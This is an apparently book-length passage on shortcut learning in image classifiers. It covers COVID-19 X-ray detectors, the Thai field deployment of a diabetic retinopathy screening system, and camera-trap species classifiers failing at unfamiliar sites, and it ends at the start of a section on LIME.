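### COVID-19 detectors built from two collections

In early 2020, few hospitals had published X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Researchers training detectors often took positive images from one new collection and negative images from an older one. The NIH collection, a popular source of negatives, contains X-rays taken between 1992 and 2015, so none of its patients could have had the disease.

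In the pneumonia study, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. When all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, ranking by source gives an AUC of 1. A program that recognises the source therefore gets a perfect score on an internal test without using any information from the lungs.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors on data whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The AUC was above 0.99 on internal tests but below 0.8 on external X-rays. They found a similar drop with a second dataset, although its positives and negatives came from the same region of Spain.

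To find out what the detectors were using, DeGrave and colleagues first made attribution maps (heatmaps like those in the pneumonia work). The maps often highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. Next, they trained a network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. The network changed the lettering and borders as well as the lungs. Finally, they edited some of the suspected cues directly, such as by swapping the side markers between X-rays, and saw the detector's output change. This last step matters most because it tests the cue in the same way as the ink experiment. They also warned that a good score on external data would not have ruled out reliance on such cues, since some of them could work at other hospitals too.

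Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans*. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020 and, after screening, reviewed 62 in full. They judged that none of the models in those 62 papers was of potential clinical use. Some papers had taken their non-COVID images from a collection showing children aged one to five, so a model could have separated the groups by body size. Other researchers had merged existing collections and republished them under new names, so a team that trained on one collection and tested on another might unknowingly have used the same X-rays in both.

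The reviewers judged the papers' methods and reporting, and didn't run the models on new patients. They found no good evidence that any of the 62 models worked, which is a little different from showing that all of them failed. The difference would hardly have mattered to a hospital deciding whether to use one in 2020.

### Where attribution maps mislead

The COVID-19 maps were persuasive because they highlighted places where there can be no disease, such as a letter in the corner of the X-ray. Chest drains are a harder case because the tube often ends in the same space as the trapped air. A map that highlights that area could mean that the model has found the collapsed lung or that it has found the tube, and a doctor who expects to see disease there will probably be reassured.

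Some cues have no location. A scanner can leave faint noise across the whole image, and networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan although clinicians generally can't say how. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) objected that people usually read attribution maps one image at a time and assume that the cue is something they could see. A researcher who publishes the three most striking of a hundred maps may not have described the model's usual behaviour.

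Their alternative, OSCAR, compares three models. The first is the suspect model, such as a detector of fluid around the lungs. The second learns the same task from data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women. The third learns only to tell men from women. For each model, OSCAR divides every test image into regions, ranks them by importance and combines the rankings over the whole test set. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the sex classifier's than the balanced model's is, the suspect model is probably using the patient's sex. OSCAR tests this statistically, so the result doesn't depend on how someone interprets a picture.

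The method still needs a record of the suspected trait, such as each patient's sex, and enough data to train a balanced model. It also measures resemblance, not cause, since two models can rely on the same part of the chest for different reasons.

### Drains and newer medical models

Medical vision-language models learn from X-rays together with the radiologists' reports, so they might be expected to recognise a pneumothorax itself and not just what tends to appear beside one. The results so far are discouraging, though less clear than they first look. According to Pedersen and colleagues, an earlier study by Sourget and colleagues found that six medical CLIP-type models all did better on X-rays with chest drains than on those without.

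Pedersen and colleagues then examined one of the six, MedCLIP. They left its image network unchanged, attached small classifiers at 17 points along it and trained these to detect pneumothorax on NIH images. The last classifier had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a gap of 0.028 compared with 0.17 in the 2020 study. The new figures seem to compare cases and non-cases within each group, and a drain can't help a model choose between two patients who both have one. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that the shortcut had nearly gone. Comparing untreated pneumothorax patients with people who had a drain for some other reason would have been a harder test.

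The labels were also unreliable. For patients without pneumothorax, a program assigned the drain labels, and three of the five X-rays the team inspected by eye showed a drain but were labelled as having none. Errors like these tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, the team found a skull X-ray with labels for lung disease.

Their other evidence is that the classifiers' confidence in the pneumothorax cases rose sharply only near the end of the network, from the thirteenth of 16 blocks. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had found the same late rise for cues confined to one spot, such as a red square, while noise spread over the whole image took effect earlier. The late rise fits a model that detects drains, but a collapsed lung is also confined to one part of the image, so a model that detected it properly might show the same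 pattern.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a broader version of the problem, with good average accuracy hiding failures on particular findings. The study took two precautions that earlier studies had often lacked. It repeated its main test on X-rays where a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, because the NIH labels come from written reports and include patients after treatment. It also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so that more difficult cases in one group would not be mistaken for bias against it.

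There is some evidence that training with text helps a model use the relevant part of an image. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard image network could classify breast ultrasound scans reliably while giving the most weight to areas outside the lesion. Pairing images with medical text during early training shifted attention towards lesions, and did so better than two other methods the paper tested. This might help with a ruler at the edge of a picture, but it is less likely to help with a cue right beside the disease.

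### Training a model not to use the shortcut

If researchers know what the shortcut is, they can try to train a model that ignores it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. In their main chest X-ray experiment, models had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They chose training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. They tested the models on the collection's standard test set and on a reversed set, where the link ran the other way in 95% of images. The last column shows how often a simple program could tell the patient's sex from the features used for the diagnosis (50% is chance).

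| Training method | AUC, standard test | AUC, reversed test | Sex identified from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |

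With ordinary training, the model did worse than chance once the link between sex and disease was reversed. Rebalancing fixed most of this by repeating the rare combinations during training until sex no longer predicted the disease. Adversarial training rewards the network for features that a second network can't use to predict the patient's sex. The remaining methods split the features into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalise any statistical link between them. These methods differ in how they measure that link, which greatly affects the results. One of them lowered the standard score from 0.79 to 0.74 and barely helped on the reversed test.

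Rebalancing did almost as well as the best methods on the reversed test, although its features still revealed the patient's sex two times out of three. A model's features can contain information that the model doesn't rely on, as the pneumonia study found with hospital departments. This might be one reason removing traces of the hospital from a network's features has not reliably improved its results at other hospitals.

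The mutual information method multiplies the training work because it has to keep retraining a second network to estimate the link. Müller and Berens found that combining rebalancing with a method like distance correlation took about as much computing as rebalancing alone. Labelling is probably a larger burden than computing, since every method in the table requires the shortcut's value for each training image. Hospitals record sex routinely, but someone has to look at an X-ray to see whether it shows a drain.

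The benefits also depend on how strong the shortcut is. In a companion experiment with handwritten digits, where the shortcut was the thickness of the writing, the methods made little difference until thickness predicted the label more than 85% of the time. In the chest X-rays, results for weaker shortcuts were mixed. A shortcut that predicts the label 95% of the time is rare in ordinary hospital data, but those in the COVID-19 collections were even stronger. Rebalancing could not have helped there because there were no rare combinations to repeat, such as a COVID-19 patient from the older collection or a healthy patient from the new one.

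*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a way to train a network without labelling the shortcut in every image, which could save a great deal of work with 100,000 X-rays. A "teacher" network was trained on a small, hand-picked set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network was then trained on the full, biased collection, both to learn the labels and to match the teacher's predictions at several depths of the network. In many experiments, the student did about as well as a model trained on unbiased data, including on images from other sources. But someone still has to choose the small set, and a person who didn't know that drains were a problem would have had no reason to balance it for drains.

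## Eye screening in Thai clinics

Researchers tested most medical classifiers of this period on stored images and could leave out any that were too blurred to use, but a clinic still has to decide what to do for a patient whose photograph is blurred. Nurses in Thailand began using Google's system for diabetic eye disease in December 2018, and a team from the company watched them work. The system seldom misread a photograph, but it rejected more than a fifth of those the nurses took. At first, the clinics told every patient with a rejected photograph to see a specialist elsewhere.

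### A high score on usable photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it every year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, or one specialist for every 22,500 patients.

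Google's system grew out of the network that Gulshan and colleagues had described in 2016. *Deep Learning on Retina Images as Screening Tool for Diagnostic Decision Support* (2018) explains that the developers trained ten networks on 128,175 photographs and averaged their predictions. A group of 54 eye doctors and final-year trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times, recording how severe the disease was and whether the photograph was clear enough to grade. A network can use the second label to learn to recognise unclear photographs. The system received European approval as a medical device in 2018 under the name ARDA, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*.

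The first Thai test used photographs that the national screening programme had already taken. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the system with the programme's own graders on 25,326 images. The system caught 97% of the cases that needed referral and the graders caught 74%, while specificity was 96% for the system and 98% for the graders. This external test was demanding in one respect, because the programme used many kinds of camera, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. However, all the images were gradable, so the study measured how well the system read usable photographs, but a clinic also needs to know how many of its photographs will be usable.

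### A visit to the clinic

Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They visited regularly over eight months, alongside a trial of the system's accuracy.

Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and the patient went home. If the photographs looked normal, the nurse usually emailed them to an eye doctor in a batch covering several weeks, and answers came back one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and heard back within days, or occasionally hours. At worst, the whole process took ten weeks. Most nurses felt able to spot disease but not to grade it. One told the researchers, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

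During the trial, a visit went like this:

1. The nurse asked whether the patient wanted to take part. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining, because a referral on the spot could mean a long and expensive trip, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.
2. The nurse photographed the patient's eyes. The programme's cameras work without drops to widen the pupil, so the room has to be dark enough for the pupil to open by itself. Only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Nurses were often photographing dozens of patients an hour.
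3. The nurse uploaded the photographs, because the system ran on remote servers. Each one took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and sometimes the connection failed altogether.
4. If the photographs were clear enough, the system returned a grade, in principle within ten minutes of the start. A patient with signs of serious disease got a referral that day instead of weeks later.
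5. If the system rejected a photograph, the nurse could take it again or try editing it. If that failed, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

The upload alone could hold up a busy clinic. Each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload and each patient needed two, so a connection that handled one photograph at a time could serve 20 to 30 patients an hour. Screening was sometimes much slower. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes.

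In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of the 1,838 photographs that Beede and colleagues counted, or 21%. The share of patients affected could have been larger, since most people have two eyes to photograph. If each patient had one photograph per eye, the share with at least one photograph rejected would have been 21% if both always failed together, and about 38% ($1 - 0.79^2$) if the failures were independent.

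For a healthy patient with a rejected photograph, the new system could be worse than the old one. Previously, an eye doctor might have looked at the same picture, seen nothing wrong and told the clinic. Now the patient had to take a day off work and find transport to get the same answer. Several nurses had hoped the system would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss ("They don't believe us," one said). But when it rejected a photograph that a nurse thought was plainly healthy, she got no such support and still had to send the patient away.

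### What a rejection does to the accuracy figures

A test on gradable images leaves out the photographs the system rejects, because a rejection is neither a right nor a wrong answer. In a clinic, whether a rejection leads to the right result depends on what the staff do next. Suppose the system matches the 2019 study's sensitivity and specificity on clear photographs, and rejects 21% of both healthy and sick patients.

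| What the clinic does with rejected patients | Sick patients referred | Healthy patients referred |
|---|---|---|
| There are none (every photograph is clear) | 97% | 4% |
| Refers them all | 98% | 24% |
| Sends them all home | 77% | 3% |

Referring everyone is safe for the sick, but it leads to six times as many needless trips. Those trips also take up appointments that other patients need, because Thailand has so few retina specialists. Sending everyone home would have missed nearly a quarter of the sick patients. The network's reading of clear photographs is the same in all three rows.

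### Failure or caution

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) treats the episode as a plain failure. It says that the developers had trained the algorithm on high-quality laboratory images, so it could not handle images from the clinics, and that the underlying mistake was not understanding how the clinics worked. The point about understanding the clinics seems right, but the point about the training images is too simple. The original training photographs came from screening programmes and hospitals, and many of them were poor. The doctors had labelled photographs for quality so that a system could tell when one was unusable.

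Rejecting the photographs was arguably correct, because blur or a dark patch can hide the damage the system is meant to detect. A model that confidently labelled such a photograph healthy would have scored no worse on a test of gradable images, but would have done more harm. The pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues could not reject X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals, so it scored every one.

People also reject photographs. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that the share its graders called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%, so 21% is high but within the human range. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, doctors used a hand-held camera on 700 patients, and 31% had at least one eye that at least one grader could not grade. This fell to 11.4% after patients were given drops to widen their pupils. The problem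 also occurs outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that in a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics.

The rule of referring every patient whose image is rejected also has a medical basis. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* notes that cataracts often make a retina impossible to photograph, and a patient with a dense cataract needs an eye doctor anyway. The study of variability among readers cites an estimate that half of patients with ungradable images have a significant eye problem.

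But that estimate can't simply be applied to a brightly lit room in Chiang Mai. A failed photograph is a symptom if the patient's eye caused the failure, but it is almost no evidence about the patient if the lighting did. Suppose that a specialist is needed by half of the patients whose eyes caused the failure and a tenth of those whose photographs failed because of the lighting. Then half of the trips are worthwhile if eyes cause all the rejections, but only a fifth are if lighting causes three quarters of them ($0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.2$). The rule gets worse as the clinic's conditions get worse, even though the network is working as its developers intended.

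So rejecting the photographs was mostly defensible, but automatically sending those patients elsewhere was not. Nurses believed that some of the rejected photographs were readable. Wherever a specialist would have agreed, recognition did fail in a sense, because the system did worse than a specialist on that photograph. The term "specialist-level" had described its performance only on clear photographs. A looser quality threshold would have produced fewer rejections but probably more wrong grades. The rejection rate alone can't show where the threshold should have been; specialists would have to grade the rejected photographs or examine the patients.

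Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a competing product, told MIT Technology Review that doctors disagree all the time. He said an AI system has to fit into a process in which people discuss uncertain cases instead of just rejecting them.

### The trial's results

Google's team changed the process during the trial. Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records, and the clinic stopped referring those patients automatically. This spared some patients the journey to a specialist and did not require retraining the system. The team also started design workshops at future sites with nurses, camera operators and the specialists who would receive the referrals.

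Two years later, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) published the accuracy results in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covering 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its reading during the visit, and a regional retina specialist also read every image as a safety check. A panel of three American retina specialists supplied the correct answers for a sample. The table gives the results for vision-threatening disease.

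| Measure | System | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive calls that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system missed about 9% of the dangerous cases and the specialists missed about 15%. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024), but the differences in accuracy and specificity could easily be. The result is stronger than the parity claims of 2016 and 2017 because the patients were coming in for routine screening and the human readers were retina specialists. However, Google helped pay for the trial, which left out patients whose eyes the clinic could not photograph at all.

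The field visits took place during the trial, so the good accuracy figures and the nurses' frustration date from largely the same period. This timing rules out an account in which the system failed in 2019 and Google had repaired it by 2022. The system read clear photographs well throughout, and its handling of unclear ones demonstrably improved.

The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, but that total combines referrals for eye disease, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight, so it is hard to tell how many patients still made needless journeys.

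In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted the accuracy results but called several claimed advantages "implied but unproven", including the idea that patients are more likely to go to a specialist if they hear the result on the spot. They also noted that slow connections and camera trouble still had no validated solutions. Thailand's ordinary graders are not retina specialists, so pairing them with the system in a routine programme might produce more false alarms than the trial did. Referrals also help only if specialists have time to see the patients.

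### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Google has since moved from running trials to licensing the model. In February 2025, Wang (2025) announced in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* that the company Perceptra would support about a million screenings in poorer Thai communities over ten years, free to patients. By then, the model had assisted with more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. In March 2026, Hassidim and Chou (2026) reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the total for India, Thailand and Australia was over a million, with results in as little as two minutes.

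These numbers are large for a medical classifier but small compared with the need. Wang put the number of Thais with diabetes at six million, so meeting the national target would take 3.6 million screenings a year. Perceptra's million screenings over ten years average 100,000 a year, about 3% of that.

Neither announcement gives the share of photographs the system now rejects or the number of flagged people who went on to get treatment. Two minutes is far better than the worst mornings of 2019, but it is a best case. Figures from the clinics with bright rooms and slow connections would be the most useful.

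## Animals in unfamiliar places: cows on beaches and camera traps

Unlike a photograph of a retina, a photograph of a cow also shows its surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) printed three photographs of cows with the top five labels from Clarifai, an image recognition service that later labelled Nepalese soap as food. For a cow in a pasture, Clarifai returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, it returned labels such as "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken by the sea, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

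Three pictures can't show how often such a service misses a cow, and the beach pictures may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the beach. In the same paper, Beery and colleagues suggested that people might remember 2017 as the year when machines passed humans at visual categorisation, and cited the skin cancer study by Esteva and colleagues among the successes. They saw no contradiction between these successes and the missed cows, because they thought classifiers did very well on images like the ones they had trained on and poorly on others. Their main experiment measured the difference.

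### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one place to photograph whatever sets off its heat or motion sensor. The background stays almost the same between pictures, and no photographer chooses the shot. Another camera in the region may photograph the same species against a completely different background. Researchers can therefore change the place while keeping the species the same, whereas it is much harder to change the hospital while keeping the kinds of patients the same.

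The study used 57,868 images from 20 cameras, each showing one of 15 kinds of animal or no animal. Beery and colleagues trained a CNN on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, and tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd-numbered days. They also tested it on nine other cameras, and used the last one to choose between versions of the model. Alternating the days spread the seasons evenly over training and test images, so changes in the vegetation would not distort the comparison.

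The table gives top-1 error, the share of cases in which the classifier's first choice was wrong, and excludes empty frames. In the cropped version, the classifier received only the part of the image inside a hand-drawn box around the animal. These cameras took bursts of up to five frames, and the last two rows count a burst as correct if the classifier got any of its frames right.

| What the classifier saw | Error at training sites | Error at new sites | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of the two errors |
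|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Whole image, best frame of a burst | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| Cropped animal, best frame of a burst | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 | 2.2 |

Beery and colleagues wrote in their discussion that the error rose by 92% in the last of these cases, but the figures in their table give 118%.

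### What cropping removed

Cropping removes most of the background. It cut error rates at both familiar and new sites by more than half, but the classifier was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new site, so background cues caused only some of the extra errors there.

With cropping, the gap in percentage points halved, which saves real work for a biologist who has to correct the labels by hand. But cropping also enlarges the animal in the classifier's input. This CNN works on squares of 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant rabbit may be only a few pixels wide when the whole image is used, but it fills the square when cropped. The closer view probably explains most of the improvement at the training sites, where a familiar background would have helped the classifier.

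A cropped picture still carries other traces of its camera. Some cameras used infrared at night and others used a white flash. They pointed in different directions, and the crop usually includes a little ground around the animal. The researchers did not test lighting, angle or camera type separately. They checked the species mix, because sites with more of the hard-to-recognise animals would have had more errors anyway. Each species made up a similar share of the two test sets, so they concluded the mix probably did not explain the gap.

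However, the mix of species varied widely from camera to camera, so the camera could be a confounder, as the hospital was in the pneumonia study. If nine in ten animals photographed at one creek are raccoons, a classifier that answers "raccoon" whenever it detects that creek will be right 90% of the time there, on both odd and even days. Measuring how much the classifier relied on such cues would have required placing the same animal in front of different backgrounds, as researchers later did with ImageNet pictures.

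In a supplementary experiment with images cropped to the animals, training on four times as many images from the same cameras raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Going from two training cameras to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. A training method meant to make the classifier ignore differences between sites did not help.

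Nine cameras are a small sample of places, so the error at other sites could be well above or below 41%. But the gap also appeared in a larger collection in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift. The collection's training images came from 243 cameras and its new-site test images from 48 others, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). A standard classifier had a macro F1 of 47.0 at the training cameras and 31.0 at the new ones. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The two test sets don't contain exactly the same species, which may account for some of the difference. Training methods designed to cope with such shifts did no better than the standard one.

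### Holding out whole cameras

Before 2018, researchers had tested camera-trap classifiers on new pictures from the same cameras that supplied the training images. Beery and colleagues cited an accuracy of 94.9% on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of over three million images from Tanzania, but none of the earlier studies they reviewed had reported results for cameras not used in training.

Dividing camera-trap images at random inflates a classifier's measured accuracy even more than dividing X-rays at random does. The frames in a burst are about a second apart, so one frame may go into the training set and a nearly identical one into the test set. Keeping bursts together fixes this, but the training and test images still share backgrounds. A stricter method puts every picture from a camera on the same side of the split. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a Canadian example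 in which the best model was right 95.6% of the time at the locations where it had trained but only 68.7% of the time elsewhere, so its error rate was about seven times as high at new locations.

Training images can end up in a test set even when a researcher tries to use separate sources. Fergus planned to test a British classifier on pictures from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate images were exact copies of images in the training archive. Fergus removed every burst that contained a copy.

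### The iWildCam contests

Beery and co-organisers turned this kind of test into a yearly contest, iWildCam. As Beery, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*, the contests always took training and test images from different cameras, so that entrants could not succeed by learning the backgrounds in the training images.

Entrants in the 2018 contest only had to say whether each frame contained an animal. In *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2019) reported that their own simple model scored 74.1% at 68 new sites and the winner scored 93.4%. They estimated that up to 5% of the labels were wrong, so the winning score was close to the practical limit. The winner combined five networks that worked on pictures shrunk to no more than 150 pixels across.

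In 2019, the organisers of the iWildCam challenge moved the test from the American Southwest to Idaho and required models to identify the species. Their own simple model got 27.6% right (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019, *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*). Idaho has moose, elk and wolves, which did not appear in the Southwestern training pictures. The model had seen such animals only in photographs that people had uploaded to the nature website iNaturalist.

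The next contest used 441 training cameras and 111 test cameras across 12 countries. In *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset*, Beery, Cole and Gjoka (2020) reported 62% accuracy for their simple model. About half the frames were empty, so a program that always answered "empty" might have scored around 50%.

In 2021, entrants had to count the animals of each species. The organisers tried three simple counting methods with their own species classifier, and all three scored worse than answering zero every time. This was partly because the scoring penalised a correct count under the wrong species twice, once for the species missed and once for the species wrongly reported. With the 2020 winner's classifier, two of the methods scored better than answering zero.

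The task changed every year, so these scores don't form a trend. They do show how much the scores depend on what "new site" means. Another camera in the same region is a fairly easy test. Another region is harder because the species are new as well as the scenery.

### Finding the animal before naming it

The 2018 study also tested detectors, which draw a box around an animal. Their average precision, which falls when a detector misses animals or reports ones that aren't there, was about 77% at the training sites and 71% at new ones. When the researchers judged each burst of photos by its most confident detection, the scores were about 85% at both sets of sites. The drop at new sites was therefore much smaller for finding animals than for naming them.

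*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reported that very few organisations had successfully used machine learning on their camera-trap pictures. Existing classifiers did not carry over to new regions and could not identify species missing from their training images. The paper proposed using a general detector, trained on pictures from many parts of the world, to find the animals. Each project would then train its own classifier on cropped images of animals that its staff had labelled.

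The detector, which became known as MegaDetector, processed 4.8 million images from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game in under three days. The project's owner estimated that it spared staff from looking at about 80% of them, because so many were empty. The detector worked well in snow, although its training set contained no camera-trap pictures with snow. It mistook branches and rocks for animals, so the team discarded detections that stayed in the same position for many consecutive frames.

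The projects still had to label pictures of animals to train their classifiers. In *A Deep Active Learning System for Species Identification and Counting*, Norouzzadeh, Morris and colleagues (2019) reduced this work with a program that selects the cropped pictures it would learn most from, so that a person labels only those. With 14,100 labels, their system matched the accuracy of an earlier model trained on 3.2 million labelled images.

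*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) tested newer networks on images from the original 20 cameras, using MegaDetector's boxes instead of hand-drawn ones. It compared results on whole images, cropped animals, and cropped animals with the remaining background erased by a second program. The table shows the results averaged over three networks.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy at training sites | Accuracy at new site | Drop (percentage points) |
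|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 |
| Cropped animal | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 |
| Cropped animal, background erased | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 |

Cropping roughly halved the drop, as it had in 2018. Erasing the rest of the background did not reduce it further, which suggests that most of the remaining drop had other causes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the erasing program worked poorly on infrared pictures and small animals.

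The new-site figures also appear to come from one camera, which Beery and colleagues had reserved for choosing between models, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The same caution applies to the comparison of the nine networks that Vyskočil and Picek tried on whole images. The network with the highest accuracy at the training sites (86.8%) had the lowest at the new site (35.8%).

*To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) confirmed on a very large collection that cropping helps, improving macro F1 by around 25%. The paper still described models as less accurate outside the ecosystems where they were trained.

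### Species classifiers at new sites in 2025 and 2026

Google publicly released one such two-stage system, SpeciesNet, in March 2025. It combines MegaDetector with a CNN trained on more than 65 million images. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reported that the system found 99.4% of the animal images from camera-trap projects held out from training. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct, so it gave the right species in about 78% of cases. When unsure, it gives a broader label such as a family.

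It did less well on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports that it gave the right species for 53.0% of them. It named a species for only 57% of the images, and 93.6% of those names were right, almost the same as in Google's test. For the rest it mostly gave broader labels, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Like the eye-screening system in Thailand, it often gave no full answer but was seldom wrong when it did. That is acceptable in a survey that biologists will check later, but a ranger waiting for an alert about a rhinoceros would not get one if the system gave only a broader label.

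A regional system called DeepFaune-SSA, which pairs MegaDetector with a classifier trained on 52,292 African images, identified the right species in 90.1% of the same pictures. Its accuracy was between 89% and 92% in desert, savanna and woodland, so it doesn't seem to depend on one kind of scenery. Two models that find and name animals in a single step, trained on the same regional data, scored only about 55%, mainly because they found no animal in about a quarter of the images. Fergus attributed the difference to design. Some of it may also come from data, since MegaDetector was trained to find animals on millions of other pictures.

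In 2026, two Kenyan groups were running one of the single-step models on live cameras instead of the better system. One of the groups used the model's elephant alerts to open a valve on a water supply.

The British test gave a similar headline result. On 20,212 MammalWeb images, Fergus's locally trained classifier gave the exact right answer for 90.6% and SpeciesNet for 59.0%. Much of that difference came from the labels the models used. When Fergus also accepted correct broader labels such as "squirrel", SpeciesNet scored 73.4%, while DeepFaune, the European model that Fergus had adapted, scored 91.4%. Local training had mostly taught the model the names that British users need. The test couldn't show whether the model had also learned to tell native red squirrels from invasive grey ones, one of the most important distinctions for conservationists. The test set had only three pictures of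 red squirrels, all from one burst, and the local model labelled all three as grey.

Detectors still make mistakes on empty frames, too. The local system reported an animal in 848 of the 2,857 empty British pictures. Its classifier had no "empty" label, so it had to name a species for whatever MegaDetector passed on. Fergus developed the local systems in both tests, and no independent group has yet repeated the comparisons.

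Developers now often give this warning themselves. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes another British model, cautions that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals". The paper adds that the model's strong test scores do not show that it will do well at a new site or with a new type of camera.

Averages over many cameras also hide how much accuracy varies between them. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, on cropped images of animals from 546 cameras. They made the task easier by giving the model a list of species known to occur at each camera. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. The researchers described predicting where the model will work well as an open problem.

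Training a model on a site's own pictures can lower its accuracy there. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model on everything the camera had photographed so far and tested it on the following period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. A camera may photograph hundreds of one species and hardly any of another, and both the animals and the vegetation change with the seasons. A method that adjusted fewer of the model's parameters and gave rare species more weight raised the average to 82.2%.

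## Backgrounds and watermarks inside the benchmarks

The camera-trap tests couldn't show exactly how much the classifiers had relied on the scenery, because much else changed from site to site. Shortcuts can also raise scores on benchmarks, even though the photographs in them come from thousands of people in thousands of places. Researchers have found shortcuts in two of the best-known benchmarks, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. The most famous example of a background cue, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, did not come from a benchmark.

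### The husky and the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple formula that weights each patch, and shows the user the patches that counted most towards the label.

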